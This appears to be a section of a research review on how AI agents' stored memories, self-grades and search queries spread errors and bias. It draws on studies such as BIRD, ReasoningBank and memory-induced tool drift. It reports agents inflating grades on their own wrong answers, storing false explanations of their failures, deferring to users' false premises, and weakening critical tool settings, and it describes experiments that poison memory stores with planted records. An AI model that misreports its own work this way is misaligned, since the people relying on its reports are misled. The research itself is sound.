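The banks show how well grades match the truth, but not whether inflated grades make an agent perform worse. To test this, Asadolahi and colleagues used the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark that an agent answers by writing database queries in SQL. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query.

The agent was based on Memento, an earlier design that learns from stored cases. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past attempts, made a plan and wrote a query. It then graded the attempt without seeing the reference query and saved it with the grade. The same model, which the paper does not name, did the planning, writing and grading.

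Retrieval ranked past attempts by similarity alone. The planner saw the stored grades but could not use them to choose which attempts to retrieve. The test therefore measures how a grade affects the agent's use of a retrieved memory, and provides little evidence about an agent that selects memories by its own scores.

The researchers compared this agent with an identical one that had no memory and with a third version that used their correction method, LUCID. LUCID looks for signs of error that do not require the correct answer:

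- the query fails, times out or gives different results when run twice;
- it returns nothing, or only missing values, when the question calls for an answer;
- it searches for a name or similar text that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old attempt.

If LUCID finds one of these signs, it changes the stored grade from right to wrong. It doesn't edit the query or solve the task again, and the planner can still use the entry as an example of a mistake. About 90% of the entries it flagged were actually wrong, compared with about 46% of all entries, but it missed many errors.

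| Version of the agent | First task order | Second task order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

With self-graded memory, the agent scored 1.6 points higher than it did with no memory, and it could have gained 4.5 points with better grades. "Harm" here means this lost benefit, not that the agent gets worse the more it remembers.

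LUCID improved on the uncorrected grades by 1.9 points in the first task order (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). The differences between self-graded memory and no memory were 1.4 and 1.8 points. Asadolahi and colleagues give no intervals for these differences, but intervals of similar width would include zero or come close to it. There were also only two task orders, and *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which the results of two memory-based methods varied widely between repeated runs and task orders.

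The two versions with memory differ only in how they set the stored grades, so the comparison is good evidence that grades influence later behaviour. It is weaker evidence about self-grading, because LUCID added new information from running the queries, and more accurate grades should help no matter who produced the original ones. No version stored past attempts without grades, so the experiment also can't show whether the self-grades helped or hurt.

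### How strongly wrong memories led to new errors

Asadolahi and colleagues also used the BIRD records to estimate κ, which measures how strongly wrong memories lead to new errors. For each question, they calculated the share of the four retrieved attempts that the agent had wrongly graded as right. The agent failed on 32% of questions when this share was zero and on 61% when it was 100%. A straight line fitted to the data had a slope of about 0.38.

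Difficult questions could produce the same pattern, since they may resemble other difficult questions that the agent also got wrong. The researchers checked this by fitting a separate line for each of BIRD's three difficulty levels. The slopes were 0.32 for simple questions, 0.40 for moderate ones and 0.34 for challenging ones. But three levels may be too coarse to rule this out. Similar questions often concern the same database, and a database with confusing column names could cause both the old errors and the new ones.

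Some results suggest that this happened to some extent. The agent without memory failed on 47.6% of all questions, compared with a 32% failure rate on questions with no wrong but trusted memories. Memory improved overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, so good memories alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The questions with no wrong but trusted memories were probably easier.

The analysis of retrieval depth raises a similar doubt. Asadolahi and colleagues recalculated the slope for the eight most similar attempts without running the agent again, and it rose to 0.44. The agent had read only four of those eight. If wrong memories caused errors only when the agent read them, including the unread ones should leave the slope roughly unchanged. The increase is small and has no reported interval, but it suggests that nearby failures partly indicate how hard a question is. The researchers instead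 conclude that retrieving more memories does more harm when the store contains many errors. Checking whether the agent without memory failed on the same questions would help decide between these explanations.

The same problem affects their evidence that errors compound. Their second theorem, with the values measured on BIRD, predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong. The observed share was 42%, while the calculation without feedback gave 28%. But that calculation uses a 32% error rate from the questions that were probably easier. With the 47.6% error rate of the agent without memory, and the same grader approving 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, the share would be 43% without feedback.

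The share of wrong memories rose during the run and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. But the overall figures are compatible with little or no compounding, and they do not establish the third condition, that repetition strengthens a disposition more than an independent selector would.

### Gains from self-judged memory

Other systems have gained more from memories they graded themselves. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model labels each attempt as a success or a failure without an answer key. The system then turns the attempt into short lessons, using different instructions for successes and failures. For later tasks, it retrieves lessons by similarity. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On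 SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points.

On the shopping tasks in WebArena, 72.7% of the judge's labels were correct. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much these errors mattered by replacing the labels with correct ones and then reversing some at random. Results were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and best when all were.

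Randomly reversing grades spreads errors evenly over the attempts, whereas an agent's own grading errors may cluster on the mistakes it tends to make. The test therefore does not show that the system can tolerate a bias shared by agent and judge. But the agents still improved in the main results, which used the actual judge with whatever bias it had. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate in the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

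Asadolahi and colleagues see no contradiction with their own findings, since they expect self-graded memory to help wherever the agent's judgement is mostly sound. This is reasonable, but their BIRD agent approved three-quarters of its wrong answers and still did slightly better with memory than without it. Past attempts can contain useful information, such as how a database is organised, even when the final query was wrong.

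In other settings, self-written memory has directly harmed agents' performance. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that agents stored false explanations of their failures and kept acting on them despite contrary evidence. In some environments, they did worse with memory than without it, on tasks they could otherwise solve.

Whether a stored lesson helps also depends on the kind of task. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents corrected a mistake, stored a lesson and met the same task again. With the lessons, 67.3% of corrections still held at the third encounter, compared with 42.9% for an agent that only retried. A lesson could succeed in this test even if it fitted only one task. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons helped on closely related tasks but did harm on others, especially when the lessons were broad or vague. Errors built up when lessons were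 judged only by whether they improved the attempt they came from.

Repeatedly rewriting memories can also make them less useful, even without biased grading. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model's accuracy was 43.2% when it kept rewriting its stored lessons and 76.6% when it used the original records. A decline in a self-graded system may therefore come from rewriting rather than biased grading.

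### When a lesson comes from bad luck

Nakayashiki tested the ReasoningBank instructions on a problem like that of the agent that wrongly avoids an interface. In each of 256 simulated tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one of which had clearly been more reliable in a log of past runs. Nakayashiki assigned each run a success or a temporary failure, regardless of which tool the agent had used. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, the log and the result of the last run, and chose a tool for the next run.

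After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they read the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. The log and the result were in the context both times, so the lesson could only have added advice. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent of each other. Without that statement, some choices of the worse tool may have been a reasonable reaction to a possible fault in the better one.

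Lessons from lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect, with rates of 0.4% and 0.3%. A lucky success is the closer parallel to a wrong answer graded as right, so this is some evidence that inflated grades don't always mislead. However, the models could check the lesson against a reliable log, and the BIRD agent could not.

The results also varied widely among the eleven models. When given the lesson after a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Using one instruction for both outcomes, with an option to recommend no change, reduced the overall rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 3.1%. The wording of the instruction can therefore affect an agent's later choices even when nobody has misjudged the outcome. The study did not use self-grades or repeat the cycle, so it tested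 only how a stored lesson affects the next decision.

### Evidence from other repeated loops

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the BIRD experiment or the grader comparison. The closest separate test of a repeated loop is in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first planted false records in a store. Their agents then answered questions using records drawn at random from the store and wrote their conclusions back to it, deleting nothing.

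Most stores ended up either largely free of false records or almost full of them. When 90% of the starting records were false, only 3.6% of 220 runs finished in a middle range that would have held 20.6% if the outcomes had been spread evenly. The mean of a few runs can therefore describe a store that hardly ever occurs, which is another reason for caution about results from two or three seeds. In tests with frontier models, false records took over in 85% of runs, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

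Models copied false records more often when their prior knowledge of a fact was weaker. When every retrieved record was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of facts on which their prior knowledge was weakest, and 41% of the time for the third on which it was strongest. Because the records were planted, this experiment tests how errors persist and spread. The models did not grade the records.

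One attempted remedy, which admitted new records only if they passed a consistency check, made matters worse. The check favoured the false majority, and more than 99% of the stored records ended up false. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) also screens new records. It has different models carry out tasks, extract lessons and review them, and stores a lesson only if the reviewers are unanimous. This should help if the reviewers make different mistakes, but the GPT panel in the grader comparison was usually wrong even when it was unanimous.

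Chen and colleagues also found that replacing random retrieval with a ranking by embeddings changed the share of stores taken over by false records by 50 percentage points, so the result of a loop can depend heavily on the retrieval rule. The BIRD agent's store stayed in a moderate range when attempts were ranked by similarity, but it might not have if the agent's own grades had also determined which attempts were retrieved.

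## Experiments on queries written under a prior belief

In the BIRD experiment, the program looked up past attempts by their similarity to the question, so the model never wrote a search query. A model that writes its own queries might mainly find what fits a belief it already has, like an agent that asks only what went well in the billing move. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this on small collections of documents in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They logged each query, its results, the documents the agent opened and its final answer to see at which stage a wrong belief caused errors.

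### A wrong suggestion, stage by stage

A program generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. Because the people and events are invented, a model cannot answer from what it learned in training. The belief test uses 200 of these worlds, and in one of them the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time support the right author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later records name the wrong one, Maren Corvane.

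The agent has eight tool calls, each of which can run a keyword search that returns up to three titles with short snippets, or open a document in full. In one condition the agent receives only the question, and in another the user adds: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Counter-evidence means any document that supports the right author. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when the user makes the wrong suggestion.

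| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
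| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The small changes for the last three models could be due to chance. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its answers were empty.

The two GPT models failed at the search step. Luna retrieved counter-evidence in 76% of worlds without the suggestion and in 20.5% with it. Sol's accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as the rate at which it opened counter-evidence, and in the 66 worlds where it opened some, it never gave the user's answer. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved counter-evidence but opened it much less often.

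Haiku found and opened counter-evidence about as often with the suggestion as without it, so its errors arose after the search. In runs where it had opened counter-evidence, it still gave the wrong author 18% of the time with the suggestion and 5% without. The figures were 25% and 1% for GLM-5, and 45% and 23% for MiniMax. Replacing these three models' queries with neutral ones would probably help little, because the models already had the evidence they needed.

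The GPT models' queries changed a great deal. The share of Luna's searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong author rose from 40% to 84%, and the share of its queries that contained that author's name rose from 14% to 79%. This may reflect a preference for agreeable evidence, but the user had asked the agent to check a name, and searching for that name is a sensible way to start. The search tool matched keywords, and the records for the two authors used different vocabularies, so a query with the wrong name would tend to miss the records for the right one. Xiao and Yu acknowledge they cannot separate the two explanations. In a memory store, records for and against a method often share most of their words, so repeating a name might do less harm there.

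It is also unclear whether the experiment tested the agent's own belief, since the agent may have trusted the user or tried to please them. Correct suggestions also raised accuracy, by 2 to 30.5 points. Luna gained the most from them, although its readiness to follow suggestions hurt it when they were wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside fictional worlds. When a question about the news contained a false premise, GPT-5 accepted it 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20% of the time, and the chatbots then gathered information that fitted the premise.

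### When the hypothesis is the agent's own

Xiao and Yu also ran a condition without a suggestion from the user, in which they prompted the agent to state an initial hypothesis in one sentence before searching. This is the closest of their tests to an agent that searches under its own disposition, and it had little effect. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points across the models, and only the largest gain, for GLM-5, was statistically significant.

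The result counts against the idea that any stated hypothesis distorts the search that follows. But the names in this world are invented, so a model has no reason to guess Maren Corvane. Its hypothesis may often have named neither candidate, and such a hypothesis could hardly have steered the search towards the wrong one. Xiao and Yu report accuracy for this condition but no breakdown by stage, so one-sided searches that still ended in the right answer would not show up. An agent with a memory usually has some grounds for its belief, such as three failed attempts with a tool. An experimenter could imitate this by having the agent read several records that favour Corvane before it forms a hypothesis and searches the rest.

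Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, come closer to this because their agents began to lean one way from what they read. They ran a public research agent in pairs on 36 questions. Both runs in a pair started with the same query and pool of documents, but the search tool put supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 63.9% of pairs. Early evidence therefore appears to influence later queries even when no user states a belief. However, that figure includes any difference between the queries, and two differently worded queries can be equally fair.

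The order of results within a single page also matters. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the first page always contained one document for the right candidate, one for the wrong candidate and one neutral document. Putting the wrong one above the right one made agents adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with reliable data. When models were given all the evidence in full, with no searching, the order had a detectable effect on only one model. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason to record the order of retrieved memories as well as which ones came back. A high importance score could change an agent's answer by moving an entry to the top of a page it would have been on anyway.

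### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

If a one-sided search causes the error, telling the agent to search the other side should correct it. Xiao and Yu tried two extra instructions in the condition with the wrong suggestion. The first was to search explicitly for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was to read at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the change in points compared with the same condition without the extra instruction.

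| Model | Search against: opened counter-evidence | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
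| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling Sol to search for evidence against the hypothesis recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and the gain matched the increase in counter-evidence that Sol opened. This supports the view that one-sided retrieval had caused most of its errors, although the instruction could also have made Sol more sceptical of the user.

The instruction to read both sides helped less, perhaps because it applies only to candidates the agent has already seen. An agent that has found only one candidate can follow the instruction without looking for another.

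GLM-5 gained 30 points although it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. It was already opening the right documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu describe these tests, which they ran on only six models, as exploratory. But the results are a reason to be careful about judging a memory system by the balance of what it retrieves, since a more balanced set of entries can go with worse answers.

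*Explore Before Committing* (2026) proposes intervening earlier, before the agent has a leading hypothesis. Its system generates several hypotheses at the start and runs a separate search for each. It does the same at later points where more than one direction looks plausible.

### How models choose tests of a hypothesis

A document search can only find what somebody has written, but in other tasks an agent can test its belief by asking for a new observation. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of testing in *Failing to Falsify*, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised for people in 1960.

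The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, for example 12, −36, −36. It guesses the rule, proposes three numbers of its own, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for 45 turns. Suppose the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the model guesses that the second and third are equal. If it proposes 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, the answer is "yes" both times and it keeps its wrong guess. If it proposes 2, 4, 6, which should fail under its guess, the answer is again "yes", which refutes the guess.

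Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games with each of eleven models, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. For each model, they divided the number of tests that would fail if its current guess were right by the number that would pass. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so tests of the first kind made up between 12% and 42% of the total, depending on the model. Models with higher ratios tended to find the hidden rule more often.

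The ratio is far from the whole explanation. Switching on reasoning in the mid-sized Qwen3 model lowered its ratio from 0.72 to 0.19 but raised its success rate from 23% to 34%, and the other two Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Agreeable tests can also be useful. Jhaveri and colleagues cite later work on Wason's game which pointed out that such a test can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule. Most of the hidden rules in their games were broad, which makes agreeable tests look worse than they might elsewhere. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues mathematically that choosing evidence according to one's current belief can minimise the expected error and greatly reduce how much of the past a reasoner has to remember. That argument applies to an ideal reasoner who takes into account how the evidence was chosen, which an agent fails to do if it treats the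 results of a one-sided search as a fair sample.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies from research on people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the last example, reverse it and test the result. In "Dual goal", they asked it to discover two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. They report that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but their results for individual models show that this average holds only for the six that reasoned step by step.

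| Average success rate | Original instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Training can also instil the habit of thinking in opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model on tests it had proposed while thinking this way, and its success rate rose even when it was not given the special instruction. The trained model also corrected itself better in mathematics, eventually solving 60% of a set of competition problems when told that its earlier answers were wrong, compared with 33% for the untrained model. A larger model given the same kind of training made no clear gain there.

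Any test in the game can come back "no", but an embedding search for "times this tool failed" returns the closest entries in memory, however poor the match. Unless the agent reads those entries carefully, they can look like support. A habit of agreeable testing could therefore do more harm in a memory search than in the game, but neither experiment measured this.

### Failed work, and whose work it was

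An agent's memory also contains records of its own past efforts. The agent might favour these over another agent's records because they are its own. Xiao and Yu tested two parts of this hypothesis separately, using questions that took several steps to answer.

In the first experiment, the context included a prewritten history of ten searches that followed a dead end, presented as if the agent had just made them. A control history of the same length was about irrelevant documents. After the irrelevant history, every model except Qwen3-Next always found the productive route. After the dead end, eight of the nine models changed strategy less often. The drop was 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them, while Qwen3-Next fell from 87% to 23.5%. A history of failed searches can therefore make an agent less likely to change strategy than an irrelevant history of the same length does.

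Next they summarised the same failed searches in a note and changed only its introduction. One version described the searches as the work "you have done so far", and the other attributed them to a previous assistant. They detected no effect of the label in any of the ten models, and for eight of them the results rule out an effect of more than about five points. The largest estimate was for Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less when the work was attributed to a previous assistant, the opposite of what favouritism towards its own work would produce.

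This is evidence against the claim that agents defer to their past because it is theirs. The text of the failed work seems to matter more than who it is attributed to. Another agent's notes might hinder an agent just as much as its own, and relabelling its memories as someone else's would be a poor safeguard. An agent that selects its own memories could still reinforce a disposition through which records it retrieves.

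Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They collected 245 web searches whose results were so clearly irrelevant that the right move was to search again. They presented the same results in the model's context either as the output of its own search call or as reference material from outside. Almost all the models did better when the results were presented as outside material, by roughly 15% to 30%, and were less likely to open a useless page.

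The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues changed the format as well as the attribution, while Xiao and Yu changed only the attribution. A search call and its results usually come just before opening a page, so a model may continue that familiar sequence regardless of who wrote the query. In both studies, the models mostly hadn't written the work presented as their own. Xiao and Yu wrote the histories themselves, and Zhang and colleagues gave every model queries written by Qwen3-max.

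In a further test, Xiao and Yu had agents carry out some failed work themselves, by rigging the first five result pages to favour a dead end. Many agents answered before they reached an unrigged search. Of those that reached one, 49% to 99% changed strategy, depending on the model. There was no matched group that read the same pages as somebody else's work, so these rates provide little evidence about the effect of ownership.

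If the format matters, it could affect a memory search too. An agent that calls a search tool on its own store sees its query and the results as its own action, even if another agent wrote the entries. Zhang and colleagues address this with a filter that judges the results without seeing the history of the search. When they removed the filter from an agent running on GPT-4o, its score on a 165-question test fell from 61.8% to 59.4%, or four questions.

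### From a fixed collection to a memory store

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a belief biases the queries an agent writes to search its own memory. The studies above used web pages, invented documents or number games. In the clearest cases of biased search, the belief came from a user.

Work on memory search has looked at failures that don't involve a belief favouring one side. In one case from *MemMA* (2026), an agent had to find out when a woman called Melanie went to the museum. It rewrote its query five times but kept close to the original wording, and the results drifted towards memories of parks, beaches and camping. A version that first asked what information was missing found the date. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) let an agent read and write its store at every step of its reasoning. The paper traced all the misses in one condition to how the agent read the store,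 not to the store itself.

A design in *On the Role of Contextual Information and Ego States in LLM Agent* (2025) could be adapted to fill the gap. It divides a simulated person into three modules with different outlooks, and each module writes its own queries. Each module also has its own memory bank, so the modules would retrieve different memories even with identical queries. Giving all three the same bank would show whether their outlooks affect their queries.

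The bias could be stronger or weaker when agents search their own memories instead of documents. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), drawing on research with people, argues that a habit of seeking confirmation causes bias only in combination with the environment being searched. Xiao and Yu's worlds held equal numbers of records for the two authors, so a one-sided query could miss many records. An agent that avoids an interface writes few records of success with it. Its store may become so lopsided that even a neutral query returns mostly failures, and a biased query then adds little further bias. Biased queries would have the most effect in a mixed store, for example early in an agent's life or after it takes over notes from others.

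Some designs also save searches to memory. *Memory Tax* (2026) adds past queries and the evidence they retrieved to the store, and finds that this helps later retrieval. But if the agent asked a one-sided question, that question and its one-sided results would become easier to find next time.

An experimenter could test the missing link by comparing an agent that holds the belief with a copy that doesn't, as with the pinned sentence about one-night moves. The memory store should contain equal numbers of successes and failures, and the belief should come from the agent's own earlier sessions, so that deference to a user cannot explain the result. Running the searches by keyword and by embedding would show how much the result depends on queries repeating a word like "failed".

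One part of this is easier with a memory store than on the web, because the experimenter has every entry and can compare what the agent read with everything it could have read. Xiao, Wang and colleagues developed a method for using the few documents an agent opened to estimate what the whole pool supports. They also proved that this corrected estimate cannot be used to measure how much the agent's way of searching changed what it read. That requires changing how the agent searches and running it again. Over many rounds, the original and changed agents would also write different entries. The experimenter would therefore have to run the same neutral queries on both stores at intervals, to distinguish growing bias in the agents' queries from growing bias in their entries.

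## Experiments on bias carried from stored memories into later behaviour

A one-sided search strengthens a disposition only if the retrieved entries change what the agent does next. The simplest way to study this is to have a fixed rule, rather than the agent, retrieve the past cases most similar to the current task, so that any effect on behaviour comes from the stored text. Agents set up this way also provide a baseline for those that select their own memories.

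### Errors that return through a similarity search

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. Each stores past inputs with its outputs. For a new task, the program retrieves one to four records with similar inputs, which the model uses as examples. The agent does not write a search query, and no rating affects how the records are ranked.

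The researchers found that when a new input closely resembled a retrieved one, the new output tended to resemble the stored output too, a pattern they call *experience-following*. This could happen without any influence from memory, because similar problems often have similar answers. Two cars approaching the same junction at the same speed, for example, should take much the same path. The researchers also plotted running averages, and input and output similarity can rise together as a memory store fills up.

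A further test on the driving agent gives better evidence of influence. The program retrieved the same records as before but replaced each path the agent had stored with the correct one. The two versions differ only in the stored outputs, so a gap in performance points to errors in the memories as the cause. A gap appeared immediately under all three rules for adding new records, and it widened when the agent stored everything. When the program admitted only records that passed a check against the correct answer, the agent performed as well as the error-free version after about 2,000 tasks.

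This is good evidence for the second of the three conditions, that what the agent retrieves pushes its behaviour towards what the records show, at least for errors. It also shows that errors can compound without self-rating, since the agent that stored every record did not rate any of them. The test provides no evidence about the first condition, because the agent's tendencies did not affect the search.

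The errors do much more harm in some tasks than in others. The next table gives each agent's success rate under four rules for adding records.

| Rule for adding records | Patient records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add none, keep the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
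| Add what a check against the correct answer approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything cost the driving agent 8 points compared with adding nothing, but made almost no difference to attack detection.

### Choosing what enters and leaves the store

The last two rows of the table use the same agents, tasks and search, and differ only in who approves a record. On the driving task, the stores also ended up almost equal in size, with 1,161 and 1,178 records, yet the success rates differ by 14 points. So who approves the records can matter a great deal over a long run. This comparison is close in form to the one the third condition requires.

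However, the strict checker has access to the correct answers, so it has more information as well as being independent. Comparing the language model with a selector that admitted the same number of records at random would show how much the model's judgement helps or hurts. Also, the measured outcome is accuracy, and a more accurate agent does not necessarily have weaker or stronger dispositions.

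Xiong and colleagues then tested two rules for deleting records. The first removes records that the search has rarely returned in a recent period. The second removes records that have served as examples several times with poor results on average. The first rule shrank the patient-records agent's strictly checked store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering its accuracy. But like the recency refresh in *Generative Agents*, it protects records that the search already returns often.

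The second rule improved all three agents when a strict check judged the results, raising the patient-records agent from 38.9% to 42.7% and attack detection from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged both the new records and the later results, the patient-records agent gained less than a point, the driving agent lost 3 points, and attack detection fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge can therefore harm an agent both by admitting bad examples and by removing good ones.

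The patient-records agent got its best result, 42.9% with only 248 records, when it used both deletion rules together. The formula in the 2025 preprint deletes only records that fail both tests, which should leave more records than either rule alone, but the reported stores are smaller. Anyone who wants to replicate this should therefore check the code.

The deleted records help explain the gains. Many came from tasks that looked similar to the new one, but the agent's new output did not resemble the stored one. In the version published in July 2026, Xiong and colleagues stress that even seemingly correct executions can be poor or misleading examples. They suggest using the results of later tasks as free labels for the quality of a memory. Even an accurate self-grade can't include this information if the agent assigns it when the memory is stored. But if the agent also grades the later tasks,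 the new labels may repeat its old bias.

### When a preference reaches the wrong task

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing dispositions than experiments that measure wrong answers, because the stored memories describe a user's preferences. They gave agents notes about the user's private life and then a professional task where those preferences should not matter. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. They tested whether the agent would set the tool's validation to "quick" when it should choose "comprehensive".

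The benchmark has 105 such scenarios, covering five personal traits, including impatience and extreme thrift, and seven professional fields. Each scenario has a set $P^*$ of critical settings, for which a bad value could harm performance, safety or security. The agent makes the same tool call without memories, with neutral ones ($n$) and with biased ones ($b$). A fixed rule then counts the settings $D_c$ that move from their no-memory value towards a worse one under condition $c$. The *degradation rate* and the drift are

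$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n.$$

Suppose a tool has four critical settings. If biased memories worsen two of them and neutral memories worsen none, the degradation rates are 0.5 and 0, and the drift is the difference, 0.5. Subtracting the neutral rate matters because any extra text in the context might disturb the tool call. Dabas and colleagues averaged the rates over five trials per scenario.

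Across eight models, the degradation rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. These are worst-case figures, because an automated procedure rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximise drift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version. The rates therefore don't show how often drift would occur with a typical user's notes, although the effect also appeared in models the procedure had not targeted.

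The notes might also have caused drift because they shared words with the tool, since the procedure had access to both. To test this, Dabas and colleagues swapped notes between scenarios with the same trait, so that no words from the task or its settings remained. Drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. Shared wording thus explains more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 but only a small part in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

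Another test varied the share of biased notes, and even a small share could produce nearly the maximum drift. If that holds for agents in general, a fair sample from a mixed store would often include a few biased notes, and those few might be enough to cause most of the drift. An agent that selected only biased notes would then behave little differently from one with an independent selector. The third condition might therefore fail because the second held so strongly.

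In these tests, the researchers placed all the notes in the context, without selecting among them. They also tested three memory frameworks, including Mem0, that automatically selected what to store and retrieve from simulated conversations, and the drift persisted. When the frameworks stored a preference, they often omitted its personal context, which turned a remark about private life into a general instruction. They also retrieved such notes because of superficial similarity to the task. Even a perfect search could not restore the missing context, because it was lost when the note was written.

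Drift is also possible with real tools. The researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings, such as whether a code repository is private or public, that matched one of the five traits. They then applied their procedure to samples of 50 tools, and it produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others.

The experiment supports only the second condition. The preferences belonged to the user, and the agent did not write the results of its calls back to memory. An agent that had stored notes about its own habit of skipping review might react differently, since it could treat them as a record of its methods or as a list of past mistakes.

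### An attempt to separate content from retrieval

A biased memory store can affect an agent through what the entries contain or through which entries are retrieved. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately. A first agent wrote four answers to each open question, and an evaluator chose one of the four to store. A biased evaluator gave extra credit either for length or for phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show". A second agent then answered new questions with five examples retrieved from either the biased store or one filled by an unbiased evaluator.

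Liu measured the effect with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average amount that scores in one set must change to match another set. In the main test, the program merged entries without losing information, so faulty summaries could not have caused the effect.

| Bias and model | Distance between biased and clean memory | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Chat | 13.18 | 3 |
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.00 | 3 |
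| Length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Authority, five set-ups | 0.00 in every run | 15 |

Length bias spread in the oldest model but not in the two newer ones. Authority bias spread in one early exploratory run, with a distance of 11.45, but none of the 15 later runs reproduced this. The paper's abstract still includes the early figure, though it is flagged, and the graph of authority bias at different doses also comes from that run.

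Even the positive result is hard to interpret. Answers averaged 298 words in the biased store and 290 in the clean one, so the first agent had hardly passed on a preference for length. The Wasserstein distance also doesn't show whether the second agent's answers became longer or shorter. The values of exactly zero are surprising, because answers written with different examples in the context would normally differ by at least a few words. The newer models may have ignored the memories completely, or the scoring may have missed small changes.

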